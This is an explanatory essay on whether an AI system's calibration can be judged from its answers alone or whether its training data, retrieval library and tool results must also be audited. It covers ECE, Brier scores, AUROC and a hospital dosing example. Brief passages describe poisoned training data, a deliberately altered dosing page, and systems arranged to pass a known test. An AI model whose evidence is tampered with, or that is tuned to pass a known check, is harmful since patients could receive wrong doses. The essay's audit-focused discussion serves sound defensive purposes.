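# Can an AI system's calibration be judged from its answers alone, or must the evidence behind them be audited?

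## How calibration is measured and where an AI system's evidence comes from

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. An AI system that attaches a probability to each answer can be tested the same way. Its confidence is the probability of being right that it states, or that someone computes from its outputs. People and software act on that number. For example, a doctor may double-check a dose if the confidence is 60% but accept it without checking at 98%.

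Scoring calibration requires a list of answers, the confidence of each, and a reference answer for each, which is taken as true. Researchers disagree about whether this output-only assessment is enough. A language model bases its answers on training text, documents it looks up and results from other software, any of which may be false, altered, outdated or missing. Some researchers think the scores are sufficient, because bad evidence produces wrong answers and wrong answers lower the score. Others think somebody must also inspect the evidence and how it was handled, which is called a pipeline audit. A middle position is to score only the answers, but to change the evidence on purpose and score them again.

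### Confidence against accuracy

The usual formal definition of calibration for neural networks comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The definition applies to a collection of answers, so no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to distrust.

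Consider a hospital assistant, an AI system that answers staff questions about drug doses. Suppose pharmacists mark 100 of its answers (the figures are invented):

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The assistant is calibrated at 0.7 confidence and overconfident by ten points at 0.9. The gap at 0.5 is one answer out of twenty, which could easily be due to chance. Such chance gaps are a constant problem with small groups.

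Real AI systems can be underconfident or overconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three students' written answers to the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Because the task involved only three texts, the study illustrates both errors but is not much of a guide to either model's calibration in general.

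### The formulas

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers. Write wₖ for that share, pₖ for the confidence in group k and qₖ for the proportion correct:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

For the table this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06, which some papers write as 6. Real confidence figures rarely take only three values, so the assessor sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width. The result then depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a smoothed variant for that reason.

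The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer given at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The table's Brier score is 0.198, and lower is better. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than an honest best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

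The Brier score mixes several things, and a little algebra separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. In group k a share qₖ of the answers costs (pₖ − 1)² each and the rest cost pₖ² each, so the average cost is pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ. Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns this into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The squared gap is miscalibration. The remainder is the mixture of right and wrong answers inside the group, which would still be there if the confidence were exactly right. Sum that remainder over all groups, write ȳ for overall accuracy, and the whole becomes:

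Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The terms, in order, are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is an error despite its name, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from one another in accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends on overall accuracy alone. For the table the sum runs 0.0055 − 0.0175 + 0.21 = 0.198. (When a bin holds a range of confidence values the terms no longer add up exactly, because of the spread inside the bin.)

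A forecast scores better than a constant forecast at the average rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability. Siegert gives an artificial example of how easily a forecast can fail to do this. Six kinds of event are equally common, with probabilities running from 0.05 to 0.55. The forecaster gives the exact probability for five of them but says 1 for the event whose true probability is 0.55. That overconfidence alone raises reliability to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029, so forecasting the average rate of 0.3 every time would have scored better.

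AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The assistant's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,031 of them and ties in 688, so the AUROC is 0.65.

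### Why the measures disagree

Three hypothetical assistants each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The graded assistant is the one in the table. The constant assistant gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. The near-certain assistant gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98.

| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.65 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
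| Near-certain | 0.30 | 0.288 | 1.00 |

Each measure ranks a different assistant first. The constant assistant has the better ECE, but it is useless to a pharmacist who has time to check only thirty answers, because it gives every answer the same number. The near-certain assistant would be ideal for that pharmacist, who could just check every answer given 0.98, but it would badly mislead anyone who read 0.98 as a probability. Its fault is easier to fix. A rescaling fitted to answers already marked right or wrong could turn 0.98 into something near 0 and leave 0.99 near 1, but no rescaling can sort the constant assistant's answers.

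The constant assistant's perfect ECE reflects a general result. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that covers multi-step tasks, that replacing the varied forecasts in a bin with their average cannot worsen the score, even though the averaging destroys resolution.

The split also helps in reading published scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer got 70.5% right and had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Overall accuracy fixes the uncertainty term at about 0.14 for the model and 0.21 for the volunteer, so the volunteer's stated probabilities lowered the score by roughly 0.10 and the model's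 by 0.04. The volunteer was therefore a good deal better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and saying 25% each time.

### An on-device model at 99%

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. On factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%. Its AUROC was 0.471, so a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher stated confidence. Its ECE was 70.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 67.9% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of 80% or more.

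The ECE is the weakest evidence among these numbers, although it looks the most damning. If practically every answer states 99% confidence, ECE is 99 minus the percentage accuracy, which puts accuracy on these questions at around 29%. On a quiz with 95% right answers, the same habit would produce an ECE of about 4, and the stated confidence would be just as uninformative. Pandey and colleagues similarly call a large ECE partly mechanical here and base their case on AUROC.

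Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had the same fault as Apple's, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on the same questions. The absolute rates call for some caution because the marking required a match with the listed answer after tidying up the text, which can fail a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and because the logs did not record the operating system version.

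### Where the confidence figure comes from

The model wrote the 98.8% figure when asked. Assessors can also take confidence figures from two other common sources, and their choice can change whether they judge the model well calibrated.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. Long answers get tiny products, so researchers usually take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. The resulting score reflects how probable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, "1 g every 24 hours" and "1,000 mg once daily" are the same dose, but the probability is split between them. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different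 Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text, from the bare question to the prompt under which the model had produced the answer. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 and its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 in both settings, which is higher than the token score's with the bare question and lower with the original prompt. Many commercial systems do not release token probabilities.

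Asking for a numerical confidence works with any system, and users can see the result, but the number changes with the phrasing of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three ways: as a figure from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. The rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model whose stated 90% reflects its confidence should never pass. The models stated 90 or more in the great majority of responses, yet they passed on 26.8% of those.

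The remaining source is agreement. The assessor puts the same question to the system several times, with some randomness in the sampling, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share in the largest group. Four matching doses out of five give 0.8. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related measure, semantic entropy, which is the entropy −Σ p log p over the groups of equivalent answers. It is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.50 for a four-to-one split and 1.61 when five answers all differ. Five samples take five times as much compute as one, but in the Apple audit the extra compute was worthwhile. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.749 on free-form TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence, and 0.789 on school arithmetic problems, compared with 0.519.

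Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement on the same 842 questions, after recalibrating both:

| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models behaved like a milder version of the constant assistant. They were right on 28% of the questions, and their recalibrated stated confidence stayed close to that rate. This kept ECE low, but a reader could learn little from the stated confidence about any particular answer. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to larger models.

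Some studies combine sources of evidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes one confidence figure from the probabilities of the digits a model might write as its confidence, and another by averaging the confidence stated in answers that agree. A calibration result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which figure it used. Such results are often missing from public reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, does report a calibration error based on stated confidence, alongside each model's accuracy.

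### One dose question and its evidence

A 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg has acute kidney injury and has passed no urine for a day. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, was 1.5 mg/dL yesterday and is 3.0 today. The dose of the antibiotic cefepime she should get depends on how well her kidneys are working, because they clear the drug too. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* notes that overdosing is a common cause of adverse drug reactions and frequently results from impaired kidneys.

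The case comes from *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested the free versions of six chatbots on this case and two children's cases between July and September 2025. On average, 63% of the recommended doses agreed with the literature, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built on medical publications. Repeating a prompt could change the daily dose by as much as 1,000%. The chatbots acknowledged uncertainty in 37% of their responses. Newer models have since replaced these, but the choice of reference answers still matters. The study used the investigators' own consensus, and when they marked the same responses against LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, Claude's agreement dropped from 69% to 28%.

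Now give the question to the hospital assistant. Its evidence pipeline has three parts.

**Training data.** Before the hospital installed the assistant, its underlying model was trained on a huge body of text, which would have included journal articles, drug labels and probably patients' forum posts. The model's numerical weights retain the effect of that text but don't label its source or date. If most of the text about cefepime predates a change in the advice, the model will tend to give the old dose. If very little of the text dealt with failing kidneys, it may give the dose for healthy ones. Someone may also have planted false dosing advice where the developer would collect it, which is called data poisoning. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, warns that a model built on unverified or manipulated data risks harmful outputs, and recommends keeping provenance, a record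 of where data came from and what happened to it. Attribution means tracing an answer back to the training examples behind it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider its methods less mature than the calibration measures.

With **retrieval**, the assistant also searches a library and gives the model what it finds along with the question. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes such a system. Its library held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents dated 2012 to 2024. Software split them into pieces of at most 500 tokens, with a 20% overlap, and converted each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of passages with similar content. The model rephrased each question for the search, which returned the closest pieces.

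A dose question can go wrong at any of these steps. A library that spans twelve years may hold both an old guideline and its replacement, and similarity in content does not show which one is in force. Splitting a document may separate a dose table from the sentence restricting it to patients with normal kidneys, though overlap between the pieces makes this rarer. The search may miss the right page, or someone with access may have edited it. Too many documents can also cause errors, even when the documents are sound. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about invented financial records, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole folder. Accuracy fell for all six, by 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (83% to 79%) and by 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (85% to 68%). Sánchez warns that several of the study's conclusions are sensitive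 to its automatic marking.

**Tool calls.** To fit the dose to the patient, the assistant requests her latest creatinine from the hospital's records and passes it to a calculator. If the record system returns yesterday's 1.5, the estimate of her kidney function will be twice as high as it would be with today's value, because common formulas divide by creatinine. This happens even though the calculator works correctly. Today's value would also give too high an estimate, because those formulas assume a steady creatinine level and a patient who has stopped passing urine has almost no kidney function left. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) lists four steps at which such a calculation can fail: finding the right rule, turning it into a working calculator, extracting the patient's values from the notes, and formatting the result.

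In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected six classes of tool failure into clinical tasks for AI agents and counted only the tasks that an agent could solve when the tools worked. Across nine model configurations, the agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of these trials. Adding a protective layer that checks what the tools return, and determines whether a change to a record went through when that is unclear, raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

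If an assistant recommends an overdose of cefepime, the answer looks the same whether the error came from an old article in the training data, a superseded guideline or yesterday's blood test. Sánchez notes that wrong answers in general can have several causes: the search may have found too little, the right passage may never have reached the model, the model may have misread it or broken the required answer format, or the marker may have rejected a valid answer. Each cause needs a different repair. The assistant's confidence also depends on its evidence state, the set of evidence available to it when it answered. If pharmacists mark 100 answers in March, when the assistant has a current library and a working link to the laboratory, they measure its calibration in that state. The result may not hold in June if the index contains a stale guideline.

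## The case for judging a system by its answers

The hospital's pharmacists can find out that something went wrong between March and June by marking another batch of answers, without opening the assistant's library. Suppose a stale guideline has cut the accuracy of the answers given at 0.9 confidence to 80%. If the pharmacists mark 50 of these, they should find about 40 right instead of 45. A calibrated assistant would do that badly about one time in 40. With 500 answers, the expected shortfall is 50, which is more than seven standard deviations and too large to plausibly be chance. The arithmetic is the same if the cause is a poisoned training set or a broken link to the laboratory.

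The core of the output-only position is that bad evidence harms a patient only through a wrong answer or too much confidence in one, and both lower the score. An outdated page in the library does no harm if the search never returns it. An inspector who found the page would still not know how many doses it had changed, because inspection alone doesn't measure an error rate. Scoring also needs little cooperation from the developer, since anyone who can ask a system questions can score it, whereas the developer usually controls access to the training data.

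Some philosophers add that nobody could inspect these systems completely even with full access. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) say this happens either because the person can't see the steps or because they can see them but don't have time to check them all. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out that explanatory software doesn't remove the problem. If a second program draws a heat map of the parts of a skin image that led to a diagnosis, the doctor must trust that the heat map reflects how the diagnostic program works, and the second program may be as opaque as the first.

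These arguments are about computation, and they apply to some kinds of evidence better than others. Nobody can read a modern training corpus in full. But a specialist could check every document's date in an afternoon for a library like the cardiology one described earlier, and checking that a creatinine value is today's takes seconds. Opacity is therefore a good reason not to demand complete inspection, but it doesn't justify skipping inspection altogether.

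### Computational reliabilism

The most developed philosophical defence of trusting opaque systems is computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff who can't follow the calculation are still justified in believing the result, because the system gets doses right most of the time.

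On Goldman's theory the belief is justified if the process is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. Durán and Formanek thought this too lax for science and required researchers to have reasons for thinking a method reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematics, and validation compares its results with measurements.
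- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether models built on different assumptions give the same result.
- **History.** Methods that have worked tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own.

These sources must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek, whose paper first set out the theory in full, note that researchers can't trust a simulation of residential segregation if a faulty random-number generator produced its starting positions. This closely resembles a case of corrupted evidence.

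Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, later sorted the grounds for trust, called reliability indicators, into three types:

| Type of indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy and error rates, but also how people collect, curate and store the data, and how they code and maintain the system |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Whether the system implements sound concepts and theories, and the expertise of the people who built it |
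| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and testing by the wider community |

Durán considers good performance necessary but insufficient, and uses a face classifier to show why. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. Its AUROC was 0.954. (Durán treats this figure as 95% accuracy, which is a different quantity.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had learned something about the photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on the basis of its output, because the system incorporates no account of what criminality is or what causes it.

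An assessor who looks strictly at outputs could reply that Wu and Zhang tested the classifier poorly. Photographs from other sources might have exposed its flaw, and a conviction is a doubtful basis for labelling someone a "criminal". This is fair, but the assessor would have to know which other sources to try. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and a test score supports that only for cases like the ones tested. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser that had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' judgement.

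So computational reliabilism relies less on outputs alone than it first appears to. How the hospital updates the assistant's library would count as a reason for or against trusting the assistant. But Durán rejects the demand to trace how the system reached a particular output, so nobody would have to identify the page behind Tuesday's cefepime dose before believing it.

### The comparison with medical treatments

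Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Citing such cases, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, careful testing of an AI system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its workings. A plausible mechanism can mislead, as it did with some treatments that had a convincing rationale but did nothing or did harm in trials. Durán and Jongsma similarly point out that physicians operate MRI scanners responsibly without being able to explain them fully.

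The analogy with drug trials strongly supports judging an assistant without understanding its mechanism, but it gives weaker support for leaving its evidence unchecked. Medicine relies on trial outcomes to learn whether a drug works, and regulators inspect factories to make sure that later patients get the same compound the trial tested. An assistant's documents and laboratory values are more like a drug's ingredients than its mechanism. The hospital assistant also doesn't stay fixed as a drug does if someone edits its library every week or the developer replaces the underlying model.

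Regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval, because rare side effects may appear only when many more people take them. Assessors who judge an AI system only by its answers can likewise keep checking those answers after release.

### Scoring answers well

A good assessment starts with the reference answers, because the choice of reference can change a score drastically, as it did for Claude in the study by Hambrick and colleagues. The reference must also be independent of the system's evidence. If the pharmacists look up the correct dose in the same outdated guideline that the assistant retrieves, they will mark its mistakes as right. They need another source, such as a specialist's judgement or the drug level later measured in the patient's blood. Some researchers instead screen answers automatically against a medical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between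 diseases, drugs and other medical facts. The questions should resemble those that staff ask and be new, because a model may have memorised published ones.

Real outcomes can also be misleading reference answers. Durán describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted low risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate given the care these patients received, but physicians expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. Further scoring against the same outcomes wouldn't have revealed this mismatch.

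Next, the assessor should look inside the average. Suppose the pharmacists mark 500 answers that the assistant gave at 0.9 confidence:

| Patients | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney failure | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| All others | 450 | 420 | 0.93 |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 30 percentage points for patients with kidney failure. An outdated page on kidney dosing would produce this pattern, and the pharmacists could find the pattern without seeing the page.

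Multicalibration turns this check into a formal requirement. The assessor draws up a list of groups, which may overlap, and chooses a tolerance α. For every group g on the list and every confidence value p, the system must satisfy

|P(correct | confidence = p, question in g) − p| ≤ α

with an exception for combinations too rare to measure. The overlap matters because an 85-year-old with kidney failure belongs to both the elderly group and the kidney group, and the stated confidence has to be right for both.

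A simple method can also repair miscalibration by finding a group and confidence value with too large a gap, moving the confidence there to the observed share correct, and repeating. By the algebra of the Brier score given earlier, each repair lowers the score by the squared gap times the share of answers affected. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 for the kidney patients lowers it by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. One repair may make another group's calibration worse, but the Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

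The main weakness is that the test checks only the groups someone thought to list. If a corrupted page affects only patients on a particular combination of drugs, and that group isn't listed, the errors can go unnoticed in the average. Longer lists also need more marked answers. Twenty separate groups with ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, and 50 answers for each would mean marking 10,000. Someone who knows the list and the test can also arrange for a system to pass, a problem that a later section covers.

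Finally, scoring has to continue after release. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that evidence about an AI system goes out of date even if the system stays the same, because its users and surroundings change. Purely as an illustration, they model the loss of confidence as an exponential decay, C₀e^(−λt), where C₀ is the initial confidence, t the time since the assessment and λ the rate at which the evidence ages. They note that real changes are often sudden. For the hospital, this suggests scoring the assistant after every library update as well as at regular intervals. If the pharmacists wait for errors in live use, some patients will already have received the wrong dose. Testing the assistant on a reserved set of questions before each update goes live avoids much of that delay.

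### Calibration of the assessors

Srivastava and Sah also apply calibration to the people and organisations that vouch for AI systems. They imagine two organisations that each report 95% confidence that their system is operating safely. The first is right about 95% of the time when it makes such judgements, and the second is right 65% of the time. Their reports look the same, but only the first organisation's can be taken at face value. Srivastava and Sah therefore regard calibration as the property that separates trustworthy evidence from evidence in general.

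The need to check stated confidence against outcomes applies to auditors too, which supports the case for judging a system by its answers. An auditor who is 95% sure that a training set is clean has made a forecast. Unless someone later compares many such forecasts with what happened, nobody knows how reliable that 95% is. Scoring therefore has a role even where inspection is the main method. Auditors are harder to score than a chatbot, though, because they make fewer forecasts. A firm that approves ten systems a year will need years to learn whether its 95% judgements are right only 85% of the time.

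Srivastava and Sah nevertheless argue that outcomes can't settle whether to deploy a system. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when clinicians overrule it, monitors its calibration and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. They conclude that only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy the model.

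The conclusion is sensible, but it weakens the case for output-only assessment less than it seems to. A's randomised rollout, log of overrulings and calibration monitoring all produce better information about answers and their effects. Only its audit trail clearly does more, by letting an independent party check where the figures came from. The example is also hypothetical, and the general claim follows largely from Srivastava and Sah's definition of confidence as something that depends on all the available evidence.

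### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose account of opacity helped motivate computational reliabilism, also raised a difficulty for it. An error can be too rare to affect a system's success rate and still be so bad that people should stop trusting the system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, a velocity value was too large for the 16-bit format the software converted it to.

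Scoring answers is a slow way to find rare, fatal mistakes. If a system makes such a mistake once in 1,000 answers, an assessor must mark about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Durán replies that the error should be diagnosed before anyone revokes the system's standing, and proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and one of the reasons for trusting the system was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If it doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck that leaves the system's general reliability intact. This test is useful for the hospital assistant because a stale guideline would tend to produce the same wrong dose repeatedly, while random variation in sampling would not. The test has limits, which Durán partly acknowledges. Nobody could relaunch the lost rocket, and Durán attributes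 that case to an incorrect indicator.

In another of Durán's examples, NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Running the system again would reproduce the error and so show that it was systematic, but someone had to look at the records to learn that the pets' prescriptions were the cause.

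### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability isn't enough for trust because it falls short of knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 at 8:14 has a true belief but doesn't know the time, because the same method would have given the wrong answer a minute later. Many philosophers therefore hold that knowledge must be "safe", meaning the belief could not easily have been false.

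Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, which differed in irrelevant ways, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. The model learned to use those differences and did very well on test images with the same flaw. Vandenburgh thinks a hospital shouldn't rely on it even if it also works reasonably well in practice.

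Someone who judges a system only by its answers can meet part of this objection by trying the model on X-rays from a new hospital, which would test whether it depends on the flaw. Vandenburgh concedes that a system need only withstand the changes its users can expect. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may be adequate where there is almost no SARS. Deliberate attacks matter where they are likely enough, and securing the system against attackers is another way to deal with them.

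Vandenburgh also gives an example in which inspection would raise a false alarm. A program must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant value y, which is either 0 or 1, and computes z = x + 0.3xy. It reports 1 if z is above 0.5. An inspector would see that y affects the calculation and might object. But z is 0 whenever x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 whenever x is 1, so the program is always right.

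The demand for knowledge is also less pressing when a system states a probability. In a legal example that Vandenburgh uses, a company runs 80% of a city's buses, and the court has no other evidence about whose bus caused a crash. Holding the company liable on that basis would be wrong, but a statement of 80% confidence would be calibrated and would make the one-in-five chance of error explicit. However, the same 80% would apply to every crash, as with the constant assistant described earlier. Resolution and AUROC expose that fault without any inspection of the evidence, but they can't show whether a feature that separates right from wrong answers today will still do so after the evidence changes.

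### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think its defenders have measured the wrong thing, because the whole process that ends in a person's belief has to be reliable. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen may show "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

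An assessor can meet this objection by scoring the system together with the people who use it. The hospital could record the doses that pharmacists choose after consulting the assistant, separately for new and experienced staff. This takes more work than marking the assistant's answers, but it still judges the system by results.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate rises with the stakes. Calibrated confidence makes this fairly easy to handle, because users can apply their own thresholds to the same number. Let p be the assistant's confidence, L the harm of acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking it. If a check reliably catches the error, it is worthwhile when

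(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a system gives a pharmacist an answer with 0.9 confidence, and checking it counts as a loss of 1. The pharmacist should check if a mistake would be a loss of 20, since the expected loss from not checking is 2, but not if it would be a loss of 5, since the expected loss is then 0.5. People have to decide how much each loss counts. Durán and Jongsma describe doctors who receive a reliable warning that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and a better score for the warning wouldn't settle their disagreement.

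Schmidt and Blatt's remaining point is harder to answer. Most users can't assess a system themselves and need independent certifiers. Certifiers can use something like clinical trials, but Schmidt and Blatt think they also need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how these interact, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. For example, the rescue robot produces a radiation map designed for solid sources. A certifier who knows this will test the robot in a laboratory with a contaminated liquid or gas, while one who has seen only successful maps might never think to. Similarly, pharmacists who know that the assistant's kidney guideline dates from 2012 know which questions to add. A defender of output-only assessment can use such information to choose the questions and still let the answers decide whether the system passes, but somebody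 then has to examine the pipeline before scoring starts.

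## The case for auditing the evidence behind the answers

Schmidt and Blatt's certifier looks at a system's design to choose better test questions. People who favour a pipeline audit go further, arguing that some faults in the evidence won't show up in any set of answers an assessor could realistically mark. They can still accept scoring. A good score describes the marked answers, given the evidence the system had at the time, but a hospital usually needs to know about other answers too.

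### Identical scores from different evidence

Suppose two copies of the hospital assistant have the same sound library, until someone alters one copy's page on a rarely used antifungal drug to give ten times the right dose. If none of the pharmacists' test questions leads the assistant to that page, both copies can give the same answers with the same confidence. Their ECE, Brier score and AUROC will then be identical, because all three depend only on the marked answers.

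Marking random samples of answers is a slow way to find such a rare error. An inspector who compares the library with the hospital's approved documents would find the altered page without asking the assistant anything, as long as a clean copy exists.

An error this rare barely affects a system's average calibration, but an outbreak of fungal infections could make the question common within a week. Someone who plants a false page can also pick a subject that testers are unlikely to cover.

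Srivastava and Sah point out that a score can go out of date while the system stays the same, which also supports the case for auditing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, which examines the rules for using AI in New York's courts, gives the example of a legal tool whose answers go stale when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. Scoring the tool again helps only if somebody notices the change. A hospital knows when it updates its own library but may not know when a supplier alters the underlying model, and Williams notes that performance is often unstable even within one named version. So a sensible schedule for scoring already depends on some information about the pipeline, even if only a log of changes.

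### Access to the model and access to its data

The paper that most directly attacks output-only assessment is by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can put questions to a system and see its outputs. The paper compares this with two broader kinds of access, and only one of them covers the evidence:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | Main benefit |
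|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and observe outputs | Shows how the system behaves on those inputs |
| White-box | Examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further | Finds hidden weaknesses and abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Suggests what to test and where a fault came from |

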